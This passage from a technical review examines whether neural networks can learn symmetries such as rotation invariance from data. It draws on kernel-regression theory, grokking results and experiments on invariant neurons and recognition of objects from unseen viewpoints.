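The numbers α_i are chosen so that f matches every training label. This gives α = K⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of similarities between the training inputs and y is the list of their labels. The prediction for a new pose of a five therefore depends on its similarity to the training images, and the rotations of other digits help only if they move that prediction toward the correct label.

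A very wide network behaves in almost the same way, because it has so many weights that each has to move only slightly to fit the data. For small changes, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights and g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start. This is a linear model with g(x) as its fixed features. Gradient descent on the squared error finds the smallest change in weights that fits the labels. Apart from the starting output, the resulting predictions are those of kernel regression with k(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

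Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that this kernel, the neural tangent kernel, stays constant during training as the network's width goes to infinity, if the initial weights are scaled correctly. In this limit, the architecture determines how similar two images are before training.

### The error on one missing point

Suppose two classes, labelled +1 and −1, have N poses each, arranged as 2N points around a circle so that the classes alternate. If the similarity between two points depends only on how many steps apart they are, each row of the similarity matrix K is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a circulant matrix are waves around the circle, and each frequency has an eigenvalue λ. The alternating labels form the wave with the highest frequency, which has eigenvalue λ_N.

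Now remove one point with the label +1. Kernel regression gives it the value that minimises yᵀK⁻¹y while the other labels stay as they are. This quantity is the squared length of the weights needed to produce the labels y. If the prediction is 1 − ε, then y = t − εe, where t is the list of true labels and e is 1 at the missing point and 0 elsewhere. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives

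ε = (eᵀK⁻¹t) / (eᵀK⁻¹e).

Because t is an eigenvector, K⁻¹t = t/λ_N, so the numerator is 1/λ_N. The denominator is a diagonal entry of K⁻¹, and for a circulant matrix every diagonal entry is the mean of 1/λ over all 2N eigenvalues. The error is therefore

ε = (1/λ_N) / mean(1/λ).

The prediction has the right sign when ε is below 1, which means that 1/λ_N must be below the average.

With two poses per class, there are four points and the first row of K is (1, a, b, a), where a is a point's similarity to each of its two neighbours, which belong to the other class, and b is its similarity to the other point of its own class. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice), and 1 − 2a + b for the alternating wave.

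| | a = 0.5, b = 0.2 | a = 0.1, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 2.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 |
| 1/λ_N | 5 | 1 |
| Mean of 1/λ | 1.99 | 1.05 |
| Error | 2.51 | 0.95 |
| Prediction (correct label +1) | −1.51 | 0.05 |

In the first case, the missing point resembles the other class more than its own, and kernel regression confidently gives it the wrong label. In the second case, the prediction barely has the correct sign. Both cases have the same symmetry, so the difference comes entirely from the similarities between points.

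Placing the classes on two parallel rings, as Perin and Deny did, shows the effect of having more poses. For this example, let each ring have radius 1, the rings be 1 apart, and the similarity between points at distance d be e^(−d²). The points of one ring sit halfway between those of the other.

| Poses per class | Squared distance to nearest pose of own class | Squared distance to nearest pose of other class | Error on a missing pose |
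|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 1.15 | 0.22 |

Kernel regression succeeds only with eight poses, when the nearest point belongs to the right class. In the formula, more poses add frequencies with very small eigenvalues, which raises the mean of 1/λ. Moving the rings apart raises λ_N, which reduces the numerator. With no distance between the rings, the alternating wave would have the smallest eigenvalue, and the error would be above 1 for any number of poses. Success therefore requires well-separated classes and closely spaced poses.

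### From rings to digits

The rotations of two real digits alternate less regularly. An upright 4 may be closer to one rotation of a 7 than to the next, so the kernel matrix is not circulant. Perin and Deny made it circulant by replacing the entries along each diagonal with their average. This approximation is not guaranteed to be accurate, so they compared the formula with exact kernel regression on many pairs of digits, each at eight angles. The predicted and exact errors agreed well for fully connected networks with one and five hidden layers. The formula also agreed qualitatively with the errors of ordinary trained networks of finite width.

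For these networks, both parts of the formula corresponded to distances between images. The eigenvalue λ_N increased roughly in line with the distance between the average images of the two sets of rotations. The mean of 1/λ increased with the density of the poses. Perin and Deny measured this density as the inverse of the distance from a rotated image to the average of all rotations of that image. A perfectly round 0 looks the same at every angle, so its poses are as dense as possible.

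The theory becomes less exact with several images per class. In that case, Perin and Deny averaged the formula over all pairs of images from different classes. With 13 images in each of two classes, this average still correlated with the exact error but no longer matched its size. With all ten classes, it predicted a gradual rise in accuracy as the number of angles grew, and a trained network showed a similar rise. If the network had suddenly learned the rotation rule, its accuracy should have jumped instead.

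### What average pooling changes

The theory also covers convolutional networks. Their shared filters alone don't make the output independent of an object's position, although many people expect them to. If the last layer has a separate weight for each position, shifting a digit changes that layer's input. Averaging over positions first (global average pooling) keeps the input the same, provided that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the other.

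In the four-point example, full invariance makes all poses of a class identical under the kernel, so b = 1. The eigenvalue 1 − b is then zero, so the mean of 1/λ becomes infinite and the error goes to zero, as long as the two classes remain distinguishable. Perin and Deny prove that global average pooling has this effect for translations. When they tested shifted digits, the error was zero to numerical precision with pooling, while a convolutional network without pooling generalised poorly.

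Pooling does not guarantee the same for rotations. Convolutional networks without pooling did about as badly on rotated digits as fully connected ones, but those with pooling had very low but nonzero errors. Perin and Deny suspect that rotations of the same digit share small local patterns, which pooling compares regardless of their position. Consistent with this, a pooled network whose filters did not overlap misclassified some pairs of digits. The formula was also less accurate for pooled networks, probably because averaging the diagonals distorted the kernel matrix too much. Built-in invariance to one transformation can therefore help with another, but the theory does not predict when.

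### Several missing poses and small classes

The simple formula covers only one missing pose. For several, Perin and Deny solve a system of equations, one for each missing pose. In the two-ring example with eight poses per class, the error is 0.22 when one pose is missing. It rises to 0.57 for each pose when two neighbouring poses of a class are missing, and to 1.04 for the middle pose when three are missing. That middle pose is then misclassified, even though the other class is complete and five poses of its own class remain.

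Uselis and colleagues found large losses when every class lacked some values of the other factor. Accuracy on unseen combinations typically fell by 60 to 80 percent, although the networks were perfect in-distribution. Accuracy improved with more combinations per class, as one would expect if the density of poses matters, and with more classes, but more images of the same combinations helped little. The losses varied, and the drop was only 3 percent for orientation in one dataset.

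In practice, the classes with missing poses are often the rare ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, studied this with images of 49 handwritten Japanese characters. They gave the largest class 4,828 training images and the smallest five. In one version they rotated each image by a random angle, in another they varied the background brightness, and in a third they thickened or thinned the strokes. They changed each image only once, so a small class showed few values of the nuisance.

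To measure invariance, they applied further changes to test images and computed

E[KL(P(·|x) ‖ P(·|x′))],

where x is an image, x′ a changed version of it, and P the network's class probabilities. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are the same. For all three nuisances, the networks were much less invariant on small classes. Showing the small classes more often late in training improved invariance but left a large gap.

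Small classes also had fewer original images, which could have caused the trend. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave every class the same number of originals and varied only the number of changed versions per class. The trend remained, so it was largely due to the variety of changes. They leave open why networks transfer invariance so poorly, but the kernel theory suggests that this is because examples of rotation in a large class do little to make the rotations of a rare character more similar to one another.

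To address this, they learned the changes separately from the classes. They trained an image generator on the whole dataset without class labels, so that it learned to vary the background or stroke thickness of any character. They then used it to create extra training images, mainly for small classes. The table shows accuracy averaged equally over classes. The first column is for training that samples small classes more often, the second adds the generated images, and the third instead applies the true nuisance to the training images.

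| | Resampling | With generated changes | With true changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, background brightness | 42.2% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| Characters, stroke thickness | 39.5% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| Traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% | |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 74.3% | 77.3% | |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 41.0% | 42.7% | |

The generated images also made the networks more invariant on small classes. But on the first dataset, these images raised accuracy more than the true changes did, so the generator had probably learned other useful variations. The generator gave no improvement on a dataset of 8,142 species. Zhou and colleagues did not test it on rotations because they knew of no such generator that had learned to rotate images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a standard set of hand-designed image changes did better than the generator in most comparisons.

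Invariance may also fail to carry over between kinds of image. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests vision-language models on images rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had a true-positive rate of 55.3 percent on photographs but 14.5 percent on sketches. Photographs are much more common than sketches in these models' training data, so the gap fits the results for small classes, although sketches may also be harder to recognise even when upright.

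Invariance seems to transfer better when the network can also train on examples of the new classes, though this is an easier test than the missing digit. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024), whether a network had learned the right invariances mattered more for its performance on a new task than the amount of training data, the architecture or the overlap between old and new classes. Invariances learned on old classes can therefore make a representation useful for new ones.

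### Learners whose kernel changes

The theory's strongest assumption is that the kernel stays fixed. Ordinary networks can change their features during training, and in some tasks this lets them learn a symmetry from partial data. The best-studied such task is addition modulo p, where the input is two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by p. Adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second doesn't change the answer, so all pairs with the same answer are like poses of one class.

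Each number has its own input unit, so 3 is no more similar to 4 than to 50. Two different pairs that share a number in the same position, such as (3, 5) and (3, 6), always have different sums, so different pairs with the same sum, such as (3, 5) and (4, 4), never share one. A kernel that treats all numbers alike depends only on which positions match, so the nearest neighbours of any pair belong to other classes. This resembles the four-point case with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2.

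In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that learners with a fixed kernel of this kind need at least a constant share of all possible pairs, however large p is. They also prove that two-layer networks with a large enough margin relative to their largest weight need only a share that shrinks like p^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so multiplying p by eight would halve the share. In their experiments, the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted the training pairs, then changed greatly as accuracy on new pairs rose. Starting with smaller weights could remove the delay between fitting the training pairs and improving on new ones.

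Two other papers also link this late improvement to symmetry. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) proposes that the task's symmetry drives generalisation across a range of algorithmic tasks. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) studies tasks based on groups (sets of operations such as rotations or modular addition) and explains the delay as the time training takes to find the right subspace. The researchers could calculate that subspace before training began.

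One possible reason the rotated digits showed no late improvement is that the networks were trained without regularisation. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the change in the kernel to a weak pressure towards small weights, and Perin and Deny list no weight penalty among their training settings. Perin and Deny do not rule out that networks could learn such symmetries when their features change more.

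Which examples are missing may also matter. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) tested a form of kernel regression that adapts its kernel to the data. The method repeatedly fits the training labels, then gives more weight to the input directions in which the fitted function changes most. With p = 61, it trained on a random half of the 3,721 pairs and got all the others right. The learned features matched the operations that leave the sum unchanged.

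Tomàs and colleagues then held out only the 61 pairs of the form (a, a) and trained on everything else. Although the method had far more data than before, its accuracy on the held-out pairs was zero. The remaining training set is symmetric, since it contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b). Moving one random training pair to the test set broke this symmetry and raised test accuracy to 98 percent with one kernel. With another kernel, accuracy was 62 percent after they moved 100 pairs and 91 percent after 200. Moving (a, b) and (b, a) together, which preserves the symmetry, never helped.

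The method also failed when they held out a single pair, which suggests that one missing example can be harder to handle than many missing at random. Perin and Deny's missing pose is also a systematic gap, but nobody has shown that generalisation fails there for the same reason. These adaptive kernels are not neural networks, so the exact pattern may not hold in networks.

*How DNNs break the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) argues that a learner facing an unknown symmetry has to learn two functions, one that removes the nuisance and one that predicts the label from what is left. For rotations of a vector x around the origin, the first function could be the squared length ‖x‖², which is relatively easy to learn because it is smooth. Perin and Deny point out that their case is different, since a rotated digit can be closer in pixels to another digit than to its own upright version.

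### Invariance beyond the range seen in training

Other experiments train networks on every class in a limited range of poses and test them on poses outside that range. The test poses are unseen values for every class, so these experiments do not test transfer between classes, but they do test whether a network has learned more than the similarity of neighbouring poses.

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Transformer to recognise objects from the 3D coordinates of points on their surfaces. They trained it with small rotations, shifts or changes of scale and tested it with larger ones. It remained largely invariant beyond the trained range. Its accuracy on rotations was only slightly below that of PointNet, a network with special components for aligning objects. The accuracy of DeepSets, which processes each point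 separately before combining them, was close to chance on large shifts.

The Transformer's attention layers offer an explanation for the rotations. Attention compares every pair of points with a score proportional to

x_i B x_jᵀ,

where x_i and x_j are the points' vectors and B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the inner product of the two vectors. Rotating the whole object leaves all inner products unchanged, whatever the angle. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough, because attention depends only on differences between scores for the same point. In a network trained with 16 rotations of each object, the attention patterns hardly changed when they rotated new objects.

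The Transformer can use this solution because its input consists of coordinates and its architecture multiplies them together. A fully connected network that receives pixels has no comparably simple way to ignore rotation. The Transformer needed many more examples to learn invariance to transformations that change angles, such as stretching, and still did worse on them.

Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, instead trained a network to undo the transformation. They used digits on checkerboard backgrounds and left out the nines to avoid confusion with rotated sixes. Training covered rotations of up to 72 degrees either way, in steps of 36, while testing covered the full circle. The network encodes an image x, rotated by k steps, as a vector f(x) and then computes

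z = φ^(−k) f(x),

where φ is a matrix that represents one step. Training encourages different rotations of the same image to give the same z, from which a classifier predicts the digit. Because one can apply φ any number of times, the same matrix can also represent rotations absent from training. At test time k is unknown, so the method tries all ten values and chooses the one whose result best matches stored examples.

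Accuracy was almost the same at every angle, whereas an otherwise identical network without φ did much worse outside the trained range. A version trained on horizontal and vertical shifts separately also handled most combinations of the two. However, the method requires training pairs of views with known values of k and some information about when the transformation repeats. Even when Dinh and Deny let the network learn φ, they encouraged 70 applications of it to return to the start, and 70 is a multiple of both the 10 rotations and the 14 shifts in each direction.

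A single linear layer was enough to encode these flat digits. Rotating a solid object in depth hides some of its surfaces and reveals others. Dinh and Deny leave open how many layers the encoder would need to handle such rotations.

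## Invariant neurons and recognition from unseen viewpoints

Turning a solid object in depth changes its image in ways that turning a flat digit does not, because some surfaces disappear and others come into view. Several experiments test whether ordinary networks can recognise objects from unseen viewpoints, and also measure the activity of single neurons. They share an old hypothesis from neuroscience that a neuron responding to one object from every side should help a network recognise that object from a side missing in training.

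### A grid with missing cells

Madan and colleagues arrange each dataset as a square grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. They set aside one cell in every row and column as the OOD test, so a grid of five cars and five viewpoints has five test cells. They build training sets of increasing variety from the other cells, each using the same number of cells from every row and column. They keep the test cells and the total number of training images fixed.

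The experiments used digits that vary in position or size, photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable (six categories, six directions and 70,000 training images), and rendered street scenes with five car models (3,400 training images). In the street scenes, the viewpoint goes from front to side in five steps of 18 degrees, while colour, lighting, background and occlusion also vary. The networks were trained from random weights to predict both the category and the viewpoint.

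On all four datasets, training on more cells substantially raised accuracy on the held-out combinations and somewhat lowered it on new images of familiar ones. The drop makes sense, since the same number of images had to cover a more varied task. Accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose when Madan and colleagues started with the nearest viewpoints and then added progressively more distant ones. This suggests that the gain doesn't come only from training sets with more cells being more likely to include the viewpoints next to the missing one.

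Greater variety also weakens the correlation between category and viewpoint. If training includes k of the n cells in each column, a network can use the viewpoint to rule out n − k categories, and the mutual information between category and viewpoint is log(n/k). With five cars and two cells per column, using the viewpoint raises the chance of guessing the car from 20 to 50 percent. With four cells per column, the chance rises only to 25 percent. In a held-out cell, this shortcut always counts against the right answer, because that combination never occurred in training. Some of the gain from variety may therefore come from weakening the shortcut.

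Madan and colleagues also compared two ways to predict category and viewpoint. A shared network computes one representation and passes it to a small branch for each task, while the separate design uses a whole network for each. Shared networks did as well as separate ones or slightly better on familiar combinations, but separate networks did much better on held-out combinations. This was true of five architectures. Networks that shared only their early layers had accuracy in between, and it declined as they shared more layers.

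Having twice as many neurons does not explain why two separate networks outperform one shared network. Doubling the width of every layer in the shared network hardly changed its accuracy. Two separate networks, each a quarter of the usual width, clearly beat a shared network four times the usual width, which had eight times as many neurons.

A more likely explanation is that viewpoint is a nuisance for identifying cars but the target of the other task. A shared representation has to contain both the car's category and its viewpoint, whereas a network that only identifies cars can discard viewpoint. The shortcut may add to the problem, since the category branch of a shared network can easily use viewpoint to rule out cars.

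### Selectivity, invariance and specialisation

To look for this difference in the neurons, Madan and colleagues average each neuron's activity over the images in every cell and rescale the resulting grid to run from 0 to 1. The neuron's preferred category is the row with the highest average. Its selectivity S is the score (â − ā)/(â + ā) defined earlier. Its invariance to viewpoint is

I = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity),

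where the highest and lowest are taken over the viewpoints of the preferred category. Its specialisation score is the geometric mean √(S · I), which is high only if both scores are high.

The table shows two invented neurons, A and B, that both prefer Thunderbirds.

| | A, front | A, angled | A, side | B, front | B, angled | B, side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
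| Lancer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Beetle | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Neuron A averages 0.9 on Thunderbirds and 0.15 on the other cars, so its selectivity is 0.75/1.05, or about 0.71. Neuron B averages 0.6 and 0.1, which gives 0.5/0.7, also about 0.71. But A's invariance is 0.8 and B's is only 0.2, so their specialisation scores are 0.76 and 0.38. If the training set had no side views of Thunderbirds, neuron A would still distinguish them from side views of Lancers, because its activity is 0.8 for the Thunderbirds and 0.3 for the Lancers. Neuron B's activity is 0.2 for both, so it would not distinguish them.

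Swapping rows and columns gives a neuron's selectivity for viewpoint. B averages 0.4 on front views and 0.2 on the others, so its viewpoint selectivity is 0.33. Madan and colleagues call a neuron a category neuron if it is more selective for category than for viewpoint, as B is, and a viewpoint neuron otherwise.

In the last convolutional layer of the separate networks, every neuron specialised in its own network's task. In shared networks, about half the neurons specialised in each task. The median specialisation score and OOD accuracy both rose with the variety of the training set, and the score was higher in separate networks. The differences were larger for invariance than for selectivity, which fits the explanation that shared networks have trouble discarding the nuisance.

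However, the activity grid includes the held-out cells. If a neuron stops responding to its preferred car in one of those cells, its invariance score falls and the network also loses evidence for the right answer. The score and OOD accuracy should therefore correlate to some extent, whatever produced the neuron's invariance.

### Objects seen from a narrow range of directions

Cooper, Harari and colleagues tested much larger gaps in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021, revised 2025). Their networks had to tell apart 50 aeroplanes, 50 cars or 50 figures made of blocks. During training, between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in all orientations and the rest only in a narrow range, for example a full turn about one axis but no more than roughly 6 degrees either way about the second and 14 about the third. Every object had 4,000 images,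 so showing more objects in all orientations did not add training data.

The networks reached 100 percent accuracy in-distribution. For the partially seen objects, Cooper and colleagues mapped accuracy for each small region of orientations and found that it was much higher at some orientations far from the training range than at others.

They describe this pattern with a predictor that has three parts. Any two orientations of an object differ by a single rotation through some angle φ about some axis e. For each test orientation, the predictor considers its rotation from every training orientation of the partially seen objects and measures:

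- **Small rotations:** 1 − φ/π, using the training orientation that is closest.
- **In-plane rotations:** |c · e|, where c is the direction of the camera, using the training orientation that makes this value largest. It is 1 when the object has only turned within the picture.
- **Silhouettes:** the same two measures after giving the training orientations a half turn that produces a similar outline. An aeroplane, for instance, has a similar outline from above and from below.

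For example, suppose there is only one training orientation. After a quarter turn about the camera's direction, the small-rotation measure is 0.5 and the in-plane measure is 1. After a quarter turn about a vertical axis, the measures are 0.5 and 0. The two test orientations are equally far from the training orientation, but the predictor can give the first a much higher value.

Cooper and colleagues pass each measure through an S-shaped curve and add the results. With 40 fully seen objects, the sum had a correlation above 0.8 with the networks' accuracy across orientations in every condition. They fitted the curves by maximising this correlation, so it shows more about how well three simple rules can describe the pattern than about how well they would predict it. But the fit isn't trivial, because a predictor that only marked the training range had a very low correlation with accuracy.

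The small-rotation measure was the best single predictor for the block figures, while the in-plane measure did better for aeroplanes and cars. Silhouettes mattered mainly in special cases, such as recognising an aeroplane from behind after training on front views. OOD accuracy rose with the number of fully seen objects. As it rose, the in-plane measure became a better predictor and the small-rotation measure a worse one, so most of the gain was for in-plane rotations.

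OOD accuracy also rose when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the others were block figures. But here a network could recognise that an image showed a block figure and pick one of the block figures at random. With 40 fully seen aeroplanes, only 10 block figures remain, so a random pick is right 10 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent when there are 40 block figures. This could account for some of the gain.

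An experiment without any fully seen objects suggests where the success with in-plane rotations comes from. In *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023) trained networks to tell apart up to 10,000 wire figures shaped like bent paperclips. All the training views came from rotating the figures in depth about a single axis. With three or more views of each figure, the networks recognised the views in between better than expected if they matched each one to a single training view. For example, after training at −15 and 15 degrees, they did better at 0 degrees than at 30, although both are 15 degrees from the nearest training view. Accuracy also improved with the number of figures.

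But the networks did poorly on rotations about the other two axes, one of which turns the figure within the picture. No figure had rotated in-plane during training. The in-plane success that Cooper and colleagues observed therefore probably depended on the fully seen objects. Siddiqui and colleagues thought the other experiment might have been easier because its networks only had to name categories, but the revised version required networks to tell individual objects apart.

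### What happened in the neurons

Cooper and colleagues then divided the unseen orientations into "generalisable" ones, where the predictor exceeds 10 percent of its highest value, and the rest. They studied neurons in the layer before the output. If a neuron's average activity for an object is a over the training orientations and g over the generalisable ones, its invariance score is

δ = 1 − |g − a| / (g + a).

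For example, if a = 0.6 and g = 0.4, the score is 0.8. A neuron that barely responds in either case could also get a high score, so Cooper and colleagues count a pair of averages only if both reach the 95th percentile of activity over all neurons and images. They average the remaining scores, then repeat the calculation for the non-generalisable orientations.

Because of the threshold, if a neuron responds strongly in the training orientations but stops responding in the others, its score is dropped from the average instead of lowering it. Activities lie between 0 and 1, so with a threshold τ, no pair included in the average can score below 2τ/(1 + τ). If τ were 0.3, the minimum would be about 0.46. The average therefore probably understates how much the neurons' responses change in difficult orientations.

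Even so, the scores were clearly higher for generalisable orientations, and they rose with accuracy for partially seen objects. The scores for fully and partially seen objects were mostly within about 0.1 of each other. Cooper and colleagues propose that the networks learn invariant features from the fully seen objects and reuse them for the partially seen ones. For example, a neuron might learn to detect a tail fin in many orientations and respond to a similar fin on an aeroplane that appeared from only a few directions in training.

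For the fully seen objects, however, accuracy was near its ceiling even in orientations where the invariance score was low. This can happen because a last layer can recognise a car by adding the outputs of one neuron that responds to its front and another that responds to its side, and neither has to be invariant. But the layer can learn the weight for the second neuron only if training includes side views of that car, so invariant neurons should matter most when some views are missing from training.

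### Changing the training to raise invariance

A stronger test is to change how invariant the neurons are and see whether accuracy follows. Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022), in *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*, tried three changes to the training of a ResNet-18:

- **Late stopping:** they trained for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, long after in-distribution accuracy had levelled off.
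- **Tuned batch normalisation:** this common component rescales activations using a running average, which each step updates to β times the old average plus 1 − β times the average of the current batch. They tuned β instead of leaving it at 0.99.
- **Invariance loss:** they added a penalty on the distance between the representations of two training images from the same category.

Only the invariance loss targets invariance directly. Its image pairs are random, so the two images can differ in background or colour as well as viewpoint, whereas GRIT uses matched pairs.

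Sakai and colleagues used four datasets with held-out combinations and three levels of training variety, again with a fixed number of images. The table gives OOD accuracy with the invariance loss, with the number of positions, directions or lighting conditions each category had in training in brackets. The figures are probably a little optimistic because they come from the trial in which Sakai and colleagues chose the settings.

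| | Low variety | Medium variety | High variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in different positions | 47% (2 of 9) | 99% (4 of 9) | 99.8% (8 of 9) |
| Toy vehicles | 70% (2 of 6) | 80% (3 of 6) | 95% (5 of 6) |
| Rendered cars | 39% (2 of 10) | 63% (5 of 10) | 92% (9 of 10) |
| Household goods under coloured lights | 46% (2 of 5) | 74% (3 of 5) | 81% (4 of 5) |

Training-set variety made a larger difference than any of the three changes, the best of which added 22 points in one case. The next table compares each change with ordinary training over the 12 cases (four datasets at three levels of variety). The neuron score is again the geometric mean of selectivity and invariance, summarised over the highest-scoring fifth of the neurons.

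| | OOD accuracy rose | Neuron score rose | Accuracy rose when the score rose | Accuracy rose when the score did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late stopping | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Tuned batch normalisation | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Invariance loss | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |

The three changes usually improved accuracy, but late stopping raised the neuron score only half the time. Overall, accuracy rose in 23 of the 26 cases where the score rose and in 6 of the 10 where it did not. If the two were unrelated, a gap at least this large would occur about 8 percent of the time. The cases also share datasets and baselines, so they are not independent. Sakai and colleagues say the score rises before accuracy does, but they compared trained networks, so their results don't show which rose first.

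They also report a correlation of 0.891 between the neuron score and OOD accuracy across all their networks. This figure pools different datasets and levels of variety. More variety raises both the score and the accuracy, so the correlation could be high even if neither affected the other.

The invariance loss gives the best evidence of a causal link, because it acts on the representation and accuracy rose whenever the score did. But it also pulls together images that differ in background or colour, so the gain may not come from invariance to viewpoint alone. The method also had a tuning advantage over ordinary training. Sakai and colleagues chose all settings by OOD accuracy in a separate trial, but they tuned only the learning rate for ordinary training and two further settings for the invariance loss.

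Using all three changes together gave lower accuracy than ordinary training in 7 of the 12 cases. Sakai and colleagues conclude that the changes interfere with one another. If each change simply added more of the same useful invariance, the combination should do better.

### Silencing neurons

In *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) tested more directly which neurons matter. They trained networks to recognise either 388 people from photographs of their faces or the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. During training, some categories appeared both normally and with a transformation such as blur or rotation, while the rest appeared only normally. They then tested the networks on transformed images of these remaining categories.

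Zaidi and colleagues call a neuron active for an image if its activity exceeds a small share of its maximum (10 percent for faces, 5 percent for ImageNet). Silencing all the inactive neurons, 80 to 90 percent of those they studied, reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent overall. Silencing the active neurons left accuracy very low, though still above chance.

The first result follows partly from the method, because the threshold was chosen to keep the loss at about 1 percent. Together, the results show that a small set of active neurons determines the answer, but not that invariance makes those neurons useful, since the procedure silenced active neurons whether or not they were invariant.

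The rest of the evidence is also correlational. Zaidi and colleagues avoid one problem with Cooper and colleagues' score by counting a neuron if it is active for either the normal or the transformed image, so neurons that fall silent after the transformation lower the score. Accuracy on categories that had never appeared transformed still rose with this score for every transformation. As with the fully seen objects, the networks did not need invariant neurons to recognise categories that had appeared transformed.

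When only a few categories appeared transformed in training, the networks recognised those categories almost perfectly, but they also assigned most transformed images of other categories to them. The transformation had become a shortcut for predicting those few categories. The same kind of shortcut could explain why the networks of Cooper and colleagues performed at or below chance in non-generalisable orientations. Those orientations occurred in training only with fully seen objects, so a network relying on orientation would rarely choose a partially seen object.

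None of these studies compared silencing invariant neurons with silencing equally active but viewpoint-dependent neurons, which would be a decisive test. If invariance causes generalisation, silencing the invariant neurons should reduce recognition accuracy more for unseen viewpoints than for familiar ones. Madan and colleagues describe their own evidence as correlational and add that networks may generalise in ways that single-neuron scores do not capture. The results make it likely that invariant neurons help when views are missing from the training data, but how much of the OOD accuracy depends on them is unknown.

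### Can standard networks learn symmetries after all?

Perin and Deny conclude from their kernel theory and experiments on rotated digits that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry not already built into their architecture. The in-plane results of Cooper and colleagues seem to contradict this, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Rotated digits | 50 rendered objects |
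|---|---|---|
| Rotation | within the picture | in three dimensions |
| Left out of training | one angle of one class | most orientations of 10 to 40 objects |
| Poses in training | eight angles, 45 degrees apart, in the main test | 4,000 images of each object |
| Standard for success | accuracy close to that on ordinary test images | predictor above 10 percent of its maximum |

The result with 50 objects is more impressive because so many orientations were left out of training. When an aeroplane is rotated 90 degrees within the picture, outside its training range, the network has no training image of it in a nearby orientation. A method that relied only on resemblance between whole images would probably do badly. It should also get worse as more objects are fully seen, because they add images of other aeroplanes in the test orientation. Accuracy rose instead, so the networks must have transferred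 something from one object to another.

They also had much denser examples of rotation. If the 4,000 images of a fully seen object are spread evenly over all orientations, a typical orientation has another image of the same object within about 10 degrees. Cooper and colleagues got similar results with half the images, which widens that distance only to about 12 degrees. In the main test with digits, the nearest angle was 45 degrees away, and adding angles helped. Zaidi and colleagues rotated faces by 90 or 180 degrees, with no angles in between, and recognition of rotated faces improved by only a few percent even when nearly all the other people appeared rotated.

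These three results could be explained if networks needed small steps between poses to learn features that tolerate rotation. But faces, digits and aeroplanes also differ in other ways, and nobody has varied the density of poses in the 50-object experiment enough to test this explanation.

The standard for success was also much lower with the 50 objects. Cooper and colleagues deliberately set the 10 percent threshold low enough to include orientations where accuracy is only just above the chance level of 2 percent. Average accuracy in the generalisable orientations was well above chance, but the networks could still have made many errors. A network that recognised a third of the objects in such orientations would support their claim that networks generalise, but it would fail by Perin and Deny's standard.

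Differences between architectures also explain some of the disagreement. In the kernel theory's tests, convolutional networks with average pooling did well on rotated digits, so the general conclusion is too strong for them. The ResNet-18 that Cooper and colleagues used also ends in average pooling, which can be essential. When Madan and colleagues removed the pooling from their network for digits in different positions, category accuracy on held-out combinations fell to the baseline. But pooling is unlikely to fully explain the results for the 50 objects, since a vision transformer showed the same pattern.

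Long training did not help with the missing digit pose, whereas late stopping helped in most of the cases Sakai and colleagues studied. That improvement may come from late changes in the features, which a fixed kernel does not capture, but this isn't clear.

Standard networks can transfer some tolerance of in-plane rotation from one object to another, at least when training includes many objects in closely spaced poses. The claim that they cannot learn symmetries from data is therefore too strong for in-plane rotations. But this tolerance falls well short of learning the symmetry, which would let a network recognise any familiar object at any angle.

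The claim holds up better for rotations in depth. Even with 40 objects seen from every side during training, accuracy on the other objects was no better than chance in the non-generalisable orientations. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-occlusion, where one part of an object hides another. The high accuracy on rendered cars doesn't contradict this, because training included nine of the ten directions, so the nearest familiar view of the same car was only 36 degrees away. More training objects may not be enough, since large pretrained models also struggle with unusual poses.

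## Representing the nuisance separately instead of discarding it

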